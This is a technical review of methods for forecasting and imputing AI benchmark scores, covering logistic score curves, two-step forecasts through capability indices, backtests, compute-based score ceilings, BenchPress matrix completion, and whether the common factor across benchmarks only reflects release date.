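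A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks could behave this way, because early scores would come almost entirely from the easy tasks and we would learn little from them about the hard ones. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 solve similar shares of all tasks (94.9% and 93.2%), but on a set of 51 hard tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash solves 58.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 solves 88.2%.

*Prescriptive Scaling* compared the logistic curve with a more flexible rising curve, and the two did about equally well on later models. This gives some support for using the logistic curve within the range of existing data, but little for using it on a benchmark whose best score is 3%.

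### From rating error to score error

For small errors, the slope of the logistic curve gives the effect on a forecast score s:

> error in score ≈ s(1 − s) × e × error in rating

In the example with a slope of 0.01, a 40-point error in the rating moves a forecast of 50% by 0.25 × 0.01 × 40, or 10 percentage points. At 88%, the same error moves the forecast by about 4 percentage points. The exact change is slightly uneven, since a rating 40 points higher gives 92% and a rating 40 points lower gives 83%.

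A full interval has to combine several errors. Suppose their standard deviations are 20 points a year for the rating trend, 25 points for the position of the score curve, 0.002 for its slope, and the equivalent of 30 rating points for how much an individual model departs from the fits. If the errors are independent, their variances add up on the logistic scale:

| Years ahead | Forecast | Standard deviation on the logistic scale | Range within one standard deviation |
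|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.48 | 63–81% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.69 | 79–94% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.93 | 89–98% |

The range narrows even though the forecaster knows less about the third year than the first, because the curve flattens near its ceiling, which shrinks the effect of errors in its input. This flattening does not shrink the effect of an error in the ceiling itself. If the true ceiling is 84%, the same slope and midpoint give a third-year forecast of 80%, well outside the range.

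The errors in the two steps are also not always independent. If every rating is 40 points too high, the trend line and the score curve both shift by 40 points and the forecast stays the same. The forecast becomes wrong when an error affects only one step, which can happen if the trend comes from one Arena snapshot and the score curve from another.

Bootstrapping can account for shared errors. The forecaster draws a new random sample of models, allowing repeats, and refits both links to that sample. Repeating this many times gives a spread of forecasts. Each draw should take a whole model, so that an unusual rating affects both links. Pimpale and colleagues used 10,000 samples.

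Intervals for dates tend to have a long tail on the late side. In the example, the score reaches 90% after 2.2 years if the frontier rises by 100 points a year, 1.7 years if it rises by 130, and 3.1 years if it rises by 70. For RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues forecast expert-level performance around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

The small sample probably contributes to that tail. With eight models, a bootstrap sample leaves out any given one about 34% of the time. If the missing model is the only one with a high score, the remaining scores barely constrain where the steep part of the refitted curve begins.

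## Backtests of two-step forecasts against direct extrapolation

Only backtests can show whether the lower noise of a two-step forecast outweighs the bias it can add. The most direct comparison is still the one Pimpale and colleagues published in February 2025. They ran the same backtest on six methods, each of which starts from either date or compute and predicts a benchmark score directly, through PC-1, or through Elo.

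### Expanding-window backtesting

In an expanding-window backtest, the forecaster sorts the models by release date, cuts the list into consecutive groups and moves forward one group at a time. Four groups give three splits:

| Split | Fit on | Predict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| 2 | Groups 1 and 2 | Group 3 |
| 3 | Groups 1, 2 and 3 | Group 4 |

The forecaster refits the whole method for each split, then combines the errors on the three test groups into one RMSE. This mimics updating a forecast whenever new models come out while keeping all the old data. A random split would be much easier because the training data would include some of the latest models, so the forecasts would rarely require extrapolation.

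A rolling window is similar but fits only on the most recent group. It adapts faster when a trend changes, but has fewer models to fit. For example, Epoch AI found that ECI scores rose by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. Suppose a forecaster has two years of evenly spaced records on the slower trend, followed by one year on the faster one, with no jump in between. A straight line fitted to all three years rises by about 8 points a year, and its forecast for a year ahead is more than 9 points too low, which is about eight months of progress at the faster rate. A line fitted to the last year alone would be right, provided that year contains enough record-setting models to estimate the slope accurately.

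### Six routes on one leaderboard

Pimpale and colleagues took 38 models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, divided them into four groups by date and used the three splits above. Every model on the leaderboard has scores on the same six benchmarks: IFEval (following explicit instructions), BBH (hard reasoning tasks), MATH Level 5 (hard math problems), GPQA, MuSR (multi-step reasoning) and MMLU-Pro.

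Their first test asks how well a single variable predicts a later model's scores when the forecaster already knows the variable's value:

| Known variable | RMSE |
|---|---|
| PC-1 | 0.068 |
| Elo | 0.080 |
| Logarithm of compute | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

Predicting scores from PC-1 gives less than half the error of predicting them from release date. However, the test uses each later model's own PC-1 or Elo, so it covers only the second step, from capability to score, and is not a forecast. That step was fairly accurate, with typical errors of 7 or 8 points. The comparison is unfair to release date because the test includes small models as well as flagships.

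The second test covers both forecasting steps and uses only frontier models. The forecaster knows a later model's release date or compute, but has to predict its PC-1 or Elo and use that prediction to forecast its benchmark score.

| Route | RMSE from release date | RMSE from compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through Elo | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.082 | 0.105 |

When forecasts start from the date, going through PC-1 cuts the error by about a third, and going through Elo cuts it by about a quarter. If the errors are roughly normal, 95% of direct forecasts would fall within 25 points of the true score, compared with 16 points for forecasts through PC-1. When forecasts start from compute, PC-1 cuts the error by only 12%, and Elo increases it by two thirds.

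Combining the two tests shows roughly where the errors arise. If the errors in the two steps are independent, their squares add up. Elo has an error of 0.080 when the rating is known and 0.095 when the forecaster predicts it from the date, so predicting the rating from the date contributes about 0.05. Predicting it from compute contributes about 0.18. For PC-1, the corresponding figures are about 0.05 from the date and 0.08 from compute. These figures are approximate because the first test isn't limited to frontier models. But both Elo forecasts convert ratings to scores in the same way, so the larger error when forecasting from compute almost certainly comes from the line relating compute to Elo.

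A plausible reason is that chat ratings depend heavily on post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and answer well, while the compute figures mostly measure the training before it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, which uses the same leaderboard, found that post-training raised scores a lot on IFEval and MATH Level 5 but much less on the other four benchmarks. A small model with excellent post-training could therefore have a far higher rating than its compute suggests, but score about as expected for its compute on most of the benchmarks.

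PC-1, the first principal component of the leaderboard's scores, seems to be a better match for compute. In the same paper, Zhang, Jin and colleagues estimated the highest value that models typically reach on each component at each level of compute. The first three components explained about 95% of the variance, but only the first one's upper limit rose clearly with compute, while the other two were almost flat. Adding those two would therefore give a forecaster little more trend to extrapolate from compute.

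PC-1 can't have improved the forecasts in this backtest by covering more models than the target benchmark, because every model had a score on all six benchmarks. The improvement has to come from averaging out the quirks of individual benchmarks, or from fitting the score curve on all models instead of only the record-setters. This is some evidence for the regularization that Pimpale and colleagues suggested, but the backtest doesn't test the stronger argument for PC-1, which is its better coverage.

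### How much the backtest can show

The main weakness is the small number of frontier models. If the four groups are about equal in size, each has nine or ten models, many of which never set a record, so the first split fits its trend to a handful of points. Pimpale and colleagues give no intervals for the differences between routes, but they could be wide. With ten frontier models in the test groups and independent errors, each RMSE would have a standard error of about 22% of its value. The direct forecast from date would be at 0.125 ± 0.028 and the one through PC-1 at 0.082 ± 0.018. If two methods were equally good, a given one would still win on at least seven of ten models 17% of the time.

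The six benchmarks provide less evidence than six independent tests would, because a model that beats the trend on one will usually beat it on others. The difference between PC-1 and Elo from the date, 0.082 against 0.095, is therefore no real evidence that PC-1 is better. That both did better than the direct forecast suggests an advantage for the two-step method. Elo from compute did poorly, and this is the largest difference in the table, but a few unusual models could have caused it. For example, eight misses of 12 points and two of 37 points would give an RMSE of 0.197.

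The test windows are also short, some only about two months, while the forecasts that the backtest was meant to support looked nearly a year or more ahead. On a benchmark where the best score rises from 50% to 73% in a year, it rises by only about 4 points in the first two months. A forecast of no change would miss by those 4 points plus noise, and could easily beat all six routes. The backtest didn't include this forecast, which would have been a useful baseline. Short windows may also favour the two-step routes, since the relation between capability and score has little time to change.

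The leaderboard also covers only open-weight models, so its top scores come from the best open-weight models, whereas the published forecasts concerned the best models of any kind. The compute routes used the test models' actual compute, which a real forecaster would have to predict. If ten times as much compute raises x in the logistic curve by 2, misjudging the next model's compute by a factor of two would move a forecast near 50% by about 15 percentage points.

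Whether PC-1 includes the target benchmark could affect the ranking of the routes. With six benchmarks that all correlate at 0.7, including it would make the error in the first test look about 16% smaller, which is about the size of PC-1's lead over Elo in that test.

Pimpale and colleagues treat Elo ratings as relative standings, which suggests that they used a single snapshot from near the end of the period. By then, early models would have collected many more votes than they had at the first cut-off, so their ratings would be less noisy than those available to a forecaster at that cut-off. This could make the Elo forecasts look slightly better than they were, but it can't explain why the ones made from compute did so badly.

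On all six benchmarks, the model gives a single answer to each prompt. Pimpale and colleagues used the results to justify forecasts for agents on SWE-bench Verified, RE-Bench and Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. Agents work through many steps with tools, and their scores depend much more on the set-up around the model. A method that predicts MMLU-Pro scores well may also predict agents' scores well, but the backtest gives little evidence either way. It also provides almost no evidence about reasoning models.

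### Predicting scores directly from compute

The direct methods in this backtest are fairly weak baselines, since each fits a curve to a few record scores on one benchmark. Other researchers have had more success with direct forecasts. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) summarizes an early example by David Owen, which covers 36 models of different sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. Owen adjusted compute for inefficient training runs, fitted S-shaped curves to the models with less compute, and predicted the scores of those with more.

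For MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard as a whole, predictions across a tenfold increase in compute had an average error of 6 percentage points. If the errors were normally distributed, the RMSE would be about 7.5 points, lower than for any full route in the test by Pimpale and colleagues. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 18 months, much longer than a two-month test window.

The comparison unfairly favors the direct method, though. Owen held out the models with the most compute, not the latest ones, so the test didn't require predicting the effect of new training methods. He also forecast averages over many tasks, which were easier to predict than individual tasks. More than half of the individual tasks had errors below 10%, but the errors had a long tail and were especially large for tasks scored by multiple choice. Some abilities also improved so steeply that the improvement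 was hard to predict from the low scores of weaker models.

A broad average behaves much like a capability index, so Owen's results support the idea that the index, the first step in a two-step forecast, is reasonably predictable. The difference between averages and single tasks also suggests that much of the difficulty lies in predicting a particular task's score from the index.

Even for an average, it was quite uncertain when models would reach a given score. Epoch AI estimated that models would pass 80% on BIG-Bench, roughly human level, at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% chance of passing it by 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The upper estimate is about eight times the central one, a gap equal to nearly a year and a half of growth in training compute at 4.5-fold a year.

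### Score ceilings fitted on earlier models

*Prescriptive Scaling* (February 2026, presented at ICML 2026) is a much larger test of direct forecasting, using about 5,000 existing results and more than 2,000 new ones. For each benchmark, Zhang and colleagues estimate a ceiling, the 98th percentile of scores at a given level of compute. They use the same six benchmarks as Pimpale and colleagues, so the two studies are natural to compare.

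Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard's models into four periods: one up to June 2024, then one for each of the next three quarters, ending in March 2025. Using a rolling window, they fitted the ceiling on one period and tested it on the next. For each range of compute, they measured the share of later models that scored below the ceiling. If 96% did when 98% should have, the coverage error is 2 percentage points. The table gives the average error over the six benchmarks and three splits.

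| Shape of the ceiling | Coverage error, same period | Coverage error, next period |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed score, whatever the compute | 4.1 points | 3.6 points |
| A separate score for each range of compute | 1.7 points | 2.8 points |
| Flexible rising curve | 1.8 points | 2.4 points |
| Logistic curve | 1.8 points | 2.2 points |

The logistic curve did best on later models, by a small margin. Its coverage error, the difference between the actual and intended share of models above the ceiling, was 2.2 points. The intended share is 2%, so an error of that size from too many models exceeding the ceiling would mean that about 4% do. Compared with the fixed score, knowing a model's compute reduced the coverage error by only 1.4 points. It reduced the loss that the fit minimises, which also counts how far scores are from the ceiling, by about 21%.

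Stability varied between benchmarks. The ceilings in this table come from a fit to all periods together:

| Benchmark | Ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP | Did the ceiling hold for later models? |
|---|---|---|
| BBH | 70.0% | Yes, within 2 points of coverage |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.3% | Yes, within 2 points of coverage |
| MuSR | 53.5% | Yes, within 2 points of coverage |
| GPQA | 42.4% | Yes, within 2 points of coverage |
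| IFEval | 82.8% | Mostly; it moved somewhat |
| MATH Level 5 | 53.9% | No; it kept rising |

The two ceilings that moved are on the benchmarks where post-training helps most. This makes sense because post-training can improve without more compute in the original training run. Before extrapolating from compute, a forecaster should therefore check how much post-training helps on the target benchmark. Forecasts of mathematics scores from compute alone will tend to be too low.

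Zhang and colleagues also tested 2,400 open-weight models released between April 2024 and March 2026 that were not on the leaderboard. These included new families such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and some came out a year after the last period used to fit the ceilings, a much longer gap than in the main test. The old ceilings still lay above the best new scores on most benchmarks. MATH Level 5 was again the main exception, with the largest gains among models trained with a lot of compute.

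The result depends on holding compute constant. When Zhang and colleagues instead fixed model size at 13 billion parameters, the ceiling on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates in their data. On MMLU-Pro, the ceiling for that size rose from 15% to 52%, although the compute-based ceiling was stable. One likely reason is that developers now train models of a given size on far more data, and so with more compute. The stable ceiling therefore means that later developers got little more from the same compute, even though scores kept rising.

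An example from Zhang and colleagues shows why a high percentile can be safer to use than the record score. Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next-best models built on the same small base model scored 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues note that such isolated results can come from overfitting to a benchmark or from leaked test data, but they don't try to establish the cause. This one model would exclude every larger model that scored below 83% on BBH from a compute frontier, but it barely affects the 98th percentile of thousands of models.

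For the best closed models, however, compute can be a poor predictor of scores even with this method. Among models that Epoch AI had tested, Zhang and colleagues found that scores on GPQA Diamond rose clearly with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME mathematics competition did not. On the older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, more compute eventually brought little or no gain on any benchmark except MMLU. They attribute this plateau to old or contaminated tests.

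These ceilings and the two-step routes have not been tested against each other, and their results can't be compared, because a coverage error can't be converted into an RMSE and the 98th percentile is a different target from the best score. But the ceilings affect how to interpret the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues. PC-1 beat a direct fit to a few record scores, but a forecaster has a better direct method when thousands of models have been tested on the target benchmark. An intermediate variable can help most when the target has few scores, and neither study tests that case.

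### Later tests of the separate links

No larger date-ordered comparison of all six routes seems to have appeared since February 2025. Later work tests parts of the two-step route. The September 2024 backtest in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests only the capability trend, not the conversion to benchmark scores, and its forecast was slightly too low.

Kearns tests the second link on 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 tasks from BBH. For each task, he estimates the models' capabilities from the other 18 tasks, fits the link on the 80% of models with the lowest scores on that task, and predicts the scores of the top 20%. He compares forecasts from principal components with forecasts from model size alone and from what he calls a structured capabilities model, in which size influences several capabilities and scores depend only on those capabilities and measurement error.

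The structured model predicted the held-out scores more accurately than the principal components did. Kearns argues that PCA overfits the observed benchmarks because it does not account for measurement error. Model size alone was an unreliable predictor, and its R² ranged from 0.12 on a task of working out who is lying to 0.52 on one about humorous edits of names. These results are fits to all models rather than forecasts.

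This test uses more than a hundred times as many models as the one by Pimpale and colleagues, so it has much less sampling noise. But it ignores release dates and uses each held-out model's own scores on the other tasks, so it resembles their first test more than their second. Splitting models by their score on the target also makes the task artificially hard. Among models with the same capability, the training set keeps those that happened to score low, which tends to flatten the fitted line and make predictions for the best models too low. The results favour a factor model over PCA for building the capability number, but they don't show how much a real forecast would improve.

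*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* infers capability from transcripts. It groups models by the half-year of their release and uses each group to calibrate estimates for the next. The researchers show the judge only tasks that the models solved correctly, then check its estimates against performance on harder ones. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gives every new model the previous half-year's average capability.

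Over a longer history, the method was much less reliable. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat that simple baseline in four of ten tests. In mathematics in early 2025, the mean squared error was 0.24 for the three new non-reasoning models and 6.20 for the five new reasoning models, or typical errors of about 0.5 and 2.5 units of capability. For a task with a logistic slope of 1 and a true success rate of 50%, underestimating a model's capability by 2.5 units would give a predicted success rate of 8%.

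The researchers checked whether the long reasoning text itself had confused the judge. Hiding it reduced the error to 3.37, still far above the error for the other models, although with so few models the reduction could be due to chance. In later periods, the error did not grow as new models moved further beyond the most capable model used for calibration. The relation seems to have held as models became more capable, but failed when they started to work in a different way. A backtest can measure the error from such a change only if its data include one, and the data that Pimpale and colleagues used mostly end before one.

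## Predicting an untested benchmark from a model's other scores

Developers usually publish a new model's scores on some benchmarks and leave others untested. Filling in the missing scores is easier than forecasting, but forecasters may still need to do it, for example to estimate today's record on a benchmark that nobody has run on the newest models. The errors in these estimates also indicate how accurate a two-step forecast would be if its capability number were almost exactly right.

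### How BenchPress fills in a score

BenchPress, a predictor by Zeng and Papailiopoulos, uses a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks in which 23.3% of the cells are filled. They started with 188 models and 316 benchmarks, then kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. The scores come from developers' reports and public leaderboards, which use different prompts and tools. These differences can change a score by more than 5 points, which limits the accuracy any predictor can show on this data.

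BenchPress works in five steps:

1. Convert each percentage score to its logit. Ratings that are not percentages stay as they are.
2. Standardise each benchmark's column.
3. Give each model an offset for how far it is above or below average overall, and each benchmark an offset of its own.
4. Add a correction for the model's particular strengths. Each model gets two numbers, u₁ and u₂, and each benchmark gets two weights, v₁ and v₂.
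5. Undo the standardisation and the logit to get back to a percentage.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to this formula:

> standardised score = overall mean + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

Standardising gives every column a mean of zero, so the overall mean and the benchmark offsets are also zero, and the prediction is the model's average standardised score plus the correction. Suppose a benchmark's logits have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a model's average standardised score is 1. Without the correction, the predicted score is 73%. If the correction is −0.3, because the model is relatively weak at this kind of task, the prediction falls to 67%.

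The method finds the u's and v's by alternating least squares. It holds the benchmarks' weights fixed while it solves for the models' numbers, then does the reverse, and repeats. A small penalty keeps the numbers close to zero when there is little data to estimate them from.

### Evidence for two factors

The correction uses two factors ("rank 2"). Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose this number by hiding known scores and predicting them with Soft-Impute, a simpler gap-filling method. The predictions were more accurate with two factors than with one or three, on both raw scores and logits.

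A harder test removed the newest 17 models from the training data, then predicted each one's hidden scores from the older models and two thirds of its own scores. Two factors still did best on logits, but on raw scores the errors with one, two and three factors were too close to separate. The evidence is therefore weaker for a second factor than for the first.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also analysed parts of the table with no missing scores. In a block of 42 models and four benchmarks, one factor explained 90% of the variance and two explained 98%. In a block of 11 models and seven benchmarks, one factor explained 78% and two explained 91%. These blocks are small, and they did not standardise the columns, so the benchmarks with the widest spread of scores affect these percentages most.

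The first factor looks like general capability, since all 133 benchmarks have weights of the same sign on it. The second separates benchmarks for coding and long documents from those for competition mathematics and agentic search.

Missing scores and inconsistent test set-ups could affect these results, so a complete table of scores is a useful check. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models, each with two sets of agent software, on 54 benchmarks. A single factor explained most of the variation. They picked benchmarks one at a time to represent the rest, and after 12 picks, every remaining benchmark had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the 12. Difficulty did not determine which benchmarks were hard to predict. BigCodeBench is difficult but largely predictable, while the more specialised FinanceAgent and LabBench are hard to predict.

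This is evidence for a dominant common factor in agentic benchmarks, but a rank correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variation in ranks unexplained. The eight models also range from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and almost any two benchmarks will correlate over such a wide range, even if they rank the best models differently.

### Accuracy compared with other methods

To measure accuracy, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from everything else. The table shows the median error in percentage points.

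| Method | Median error |
|---|---|
| Observational scaling laws, after filling every gap in the table | 12.2 |
| The benchmark's average score | 10.0 |
| The benchmark's average, adjusted for the model's overall strength | 8.2 |
| Observational scaling laws, using the eight benchmarks with the most scores | 5.9 |
| Soft-Impute with two factors | 5.1 |
| Regression on the most closely related benchmarks | 4.7 (predicts only 79% of the hidden scores) |
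| GPT-5.5, without model and benchmark names | 4.7 |
| BenchPress | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5, with names | 3.5 |

BenchPress has roughly half the error of using each benchmark's average score as the prediction, but several other methods come close. Its main advantage over regression is that it predicts a score for every cell in the table. The result also holds on other data. On an August 2026 version of the table, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.4 points. On a table from the HELM leaderboard, the median error was 2.9 points, compared with 4.1 when using each benchmark's median score as the prediction.

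Ruan and colleagues' observational scaling laws use only a fixed set of benchmarks, and few models in a table this sparse have scores on all of them. The comparison is therefore good evidence for using BenchPress on sparse tables, but it doesn't show which method is better on complete ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos themselves consider the scaling laws better suited to predicting a stronger model from weaker ones alone.

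GPT-5.5 received the scores of five similar models for each prediction. Its predictions were best when it also received the names, probably in part because it had memorized published results. Anyone who uses a language model to forecast scores should therefore test it on results published after its training data ends.

With a median error of 4.6 points, some predictions can still miss by much more. If the errors were normally distributed, an interval containing 90% of the true scores would be about 23 points wide. The most accurate 90% intervals that Zeng and Papailiopoulos built were 27 points wide.

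The predictions are better at ordering two models than at identifying the top models, which forecasts of record scores depend on. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least 5 points, BenchPress ordered them correctly 92% of the time. But when Zeng and Papailiopoulos used it to complete each benchmark's ranking, the top tenth of the completed ranking contained only 72% of the models that belonged there.

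### Newly released models

The test on 27 newly released models is closer to a forecast than hiding scores at random, because BenchPress trains only on models released before the one it predicts. The 27 models came out between January 2025 (DeepSeek-R1) and November 2025 (GPT-5.1), and BenchPress had between 23 and 59 earlier models to learn from. The median error was 9.20 points with one randomly chosen score from the new model revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

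Counting the revealed scores as zero errors understates the typical error most for models with few scores. Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores in the table. Once ten are revealed, the median of the 21 errors is the smallest of the 11 real ones, so its reported error of 0.5 points is almost useless for judging a typical prediction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 79 scores, and its reported error with ten revealed is 5.7 points. The ten models with at least 40 scores have a median error of about 4.0 points, compared with 1.4 for the ten with fewer than 30.

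The typical model in the test has 34 scores. If the real errors follow a normal distribution, the estimated median error on hidden scores alone is a little over 9 points with one known score, about 6 with five, and 4 to 5 with ten. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the first few scores.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also searched for the most informative benchmarks to run. With GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, the Codeforces rating, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, the median error over the whole table was 3.9 points. This error again includes the revealed scores, and they measured it on the same table they used to choose the five benchmarks. Other benchmarks could be more informative for a different set of models.

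### When the predictions fail

BenchPress's errors were larger for benchmarks with few known scores, a wide spread of scores, or no other closely correlated benchmark, and for models with few known scores or no close match among the other models. Removing all models from the same developer, or all benchmarks of the same type, made no clear difference to the errors.

The age of the training models also affects accuracy. Zeng and Papailiopoulos divided the models into three groups by release date and predicted the newest group's scores from either the oldest or the middle group. With three scores known for each new model, training on the middle group gave better predictions.

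Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a second model to estimate the error of each prediction, based on how much data supports it and how far different methods disagree. A forecaster can use these estimates to decide which predictions to use. The fifth of predictions rated most reliable had a median error of 1.8 points. For a new benchmark, waiting for more models' results also narrows the prediction intervals. An interval meant to contain 80% of the true scores was 32 points wide when five models had scores on the benchmark, and 23 points wide when 20 did.

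A strong correlation between two benchmarks can be misleading if few models have scores on both. GDPval, which tests professional work, and WideSearch, which tests web search, have a correlation of 0.99 in the table, but only five models have taken both. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks will have a correlation above 0.88 or below -0.88 about 5% of the time. Someone who compared a benchmark with 50 unrelated ones would find at least one correlation that strong more than 90% of the time.

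Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, treats a model's standardised scores as a draw from a multivariate Gaussian distribution, so his method needs only the correlations between benchmarks. If a model scores 2 standard deviations above average on one benchmark, and that benchmark has a correlation of 0.8 with another, the model's predicted score on the other is 1.6 standard deviations above average. When several scores are known, the prediction is a linear regression on them, with weights calculated from the correlations.

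Smola tested this kind of prediction on 11 score matrices, using rules that select a few benchmarks to predict the rest. One rule, facility location, is meant to ensure that every benchmark correlates closely with at least one of those selected. The table shows the R² of its predictions for models left out of the fit, with five benchmarks selected. An R² of 0 means the predictions are no more accurate than using the training models' average.

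| Score matrix | Cells with a score | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 57 MMLU subjects, 5,452 models | 100% | 0.92 |
| 56 text-embedding tasks, 263 models | 77% | 0.77 |
| 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards, 118 models | 31% | 0.61 |
| An earlier BenchPress table: 49 benchmarks, 83 models | 34% | 0.05 |

On the BenchPress table, no selection rule was significantly better than choosing benchmarks at random. Smola's explanation is that too few models have scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations well. For another of his rules, the estimated correlations implied an R² of 0.76, but the actual R² of the predictions was −0.09.

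This result is compatible with the median error of 4.6 points. In the main BenchPress test, a typical model still had about 15 known scores, whereas Smola's method used at most five. R² also gives large misses much more weight than a median does. The result also depends on how the correlations are estimated. A simpler method, calculating each correlation only from models with both scores, raised the R² from 0.05 to 0.29, although the margin of error was too wide to rule out chance.

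### Models better than any seen before

Record-setting models may have no close match among earlier models. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested this case on a related task, predicting a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to at most 50 of the questions. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models.

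The simplest method averages the model's scores on 50 random questions. If the true score is 50%, the estimate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. More elaborate methods use other models' full results to learn how answers to the 50 questions relate to the overall score.

When Zhang and colleagues divided the models at random into training and test sets, a regression on 50 random questions beat most of the more complicated methods and reduced the average error by 37% compared with the simple average. When they instead trained the methods on weaker models and tested them on the best ones, most methods no longer beat the simple average, and errors grew the further the test models were above the training range.

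One exception was a method that predicts the answers to all questions, then uses its errors on the 50 known answers to correct the total. It consistently beat the simple average, but the gains were modest and smaller for the strongest models.

A likely reason is that the most informative questions change as models improve. A question that separates weak models from average ones is useless for comparing new models once they all answer it correctly. Whole benchmarks can become saturated in the same way.

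But the size of the decline may not carry over to predictions between benchmarks. A benchmark score averages many questions, so its relation to other scores should be more stable than a single answer's. Zhang and colleagues, like Kearns, chose the strong models by their score on the target benchmark, which makes the test artificially hard. On the other hand, they could always fall back on a model's average over random questions, which is right on average for any model but isn't available for a benchmark nobody has run on the model.

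In the test on newly released models, GPT-5's error was 14.0 points when only one score was known, one of the two largest among the 27 models. With five known scores, its error fell to 4.7 points, about the same as the overall median, so in this case a few scores were enough even for a frontier model.

Smola's tests on later models are less encouraging, but his main measure partly hides this. That measure, R², compares a method's errors with the errors from predicting the old models' average for every new model. Suppose old models average 40% on a benchmark, new ones score 70%, 80% and 90%, and a method predicts 75% for all three. Its R² is 0.95 against the old average because it correctly predicts a large rise, but −0.38 against the new models' own average of 80% because it does not distinguish between them.

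The choice of average used as the baseline for R² changes the results on Epoch AI's benchmark data, where new models score far above old ones. Smola used 119 models released before January 2025 to choose five benchmarks and predict the other scores of later models. When he chose the benchmarks by facility location, R² was 0.64 against the old models' average but −0.96 against the new models' own average. None of the selection rules he compared had an R² above zero against the new models' average.

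Predicting the overall rise can still be useful, because nobody knew the new models' average in January 2025. But the known scores on five benchmarks did not reliably predict which new models would do better on the other benchmarks. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the shift was smaller, predictions were about as accurate for later models as for randomly chosen ones.

New kinds of benchmark are also harder to predict. On the table built from nine leaderboards, Smola chose five benchmarks without using any scores from one leaderboard, then used the five to predict that leaderboard's scores. The average R² was 0.28, no better than with five random benchmarks. Including that leaderboard's known scores when choosing the five raised the average to 0.37, but the gain was within the margin of error.

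### A model with no scores

The BenchPress test always includes at least one known score for the model being predicted. With no known scores, BenchPress has no offset for the model, and the penalty keeps the model's two factors at zero, so it predicts the benchmark's average. If the tested models average 50% and the best one scores 85%, BenchPress would predict about 50% for next year's best model.

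A sensible forecast would require extrapolating the offset and both factors, and the second factor may depend on which developer is ahead. The offset is also poorly suited to extrapolation because, like PC-1 in a sparse table, it can be too low for new models that developers mostly test alongside other strong models. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem.

Forecasting capability adds further error. If BenchPress's errors were normally distributed, a median error of 4.6 points would correspond to an RMSE of about 7. An independent error of 5 points from forecasting capability would then raise the total to about 8.6.

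A forecaster who uses predicted scores to estimate today's record needs to make a further adjustment. Suppose BenchPress predicts 60% for each of ten new models, and their true scores vary around that value with a standard deviation of 7 points. The best of the ten will score about 71% on average, so using the highest prediction would underestimate the record by about 11 points. The forecaster can correct this by simulating the variation in each model's score before taking the maximum.

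## Whether the common factor is capability, a time trend or test preparation

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, and every index described so far relies on this. The obvious explanation is that models differ in some general ability. Burnham noted that scores would also rise together if developers were improving many separate abilities at the same time. Training models for the same kinds of test could have the same effect.

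### A factor that only restates the date

Suppose 12 benchmarks have nothing in common except that scores on each rise with release date. Each standardised score is 0.894 times the standardised date, plus noise that is unrelated across benchmarks. Any two benchmarks then have a correlation of 0.894², or 0.8. Because every pair has the same correlation, PC-1 accounts for (1 + 11 × 0.8)/12, or 82%, of the variance.

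Release date accounts for 98% of the variation in PC-1, so this is weaker evidence of general capability than it looks. If two models come out on the same day, one has a higher PC-1 only by chance. Even if it beat the other on 11 benchmarks, that wouldn't help us predict which does better on the twelfth. Subtracting the date trend from each benchmark's scores reduces the correlations to zero and PC-1's share of the variance to 1/12, or 8%.

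Such a PC-1 would still work for forecasting over time, because it rises steadily with the date and the curve from PC-1 to a benchmark score stays accurate as long as the trends continue. But it adds little to a forecast based on the date. A PC-1 built from 11 of the benchmarks explains 78% of the variance in the twelfth, while the date alone explains 80%.

An index that also predicts differences between models released at the same time is more useful than release date. Unlike release date, it can also show whether progress has slowed.

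### How much of the factor is release date

Zhu tested this on a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. The main analysis covers 12 benchmarks and the 96 model configurations with scores on all of them. A configuration is one model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear more than once. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid work: GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1 (tasks at a computer's command line), τ²-Bench (tasks for agents with tools) and τ³-Banking (multi-step banking work).

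These data closely resemble the constructed case in that the average rank correlation between benchmarks is 0.79 and PC-1 explains 79.4% of the variance. But release date explains only about half of the variation in the leading factor (R² = 0.505).

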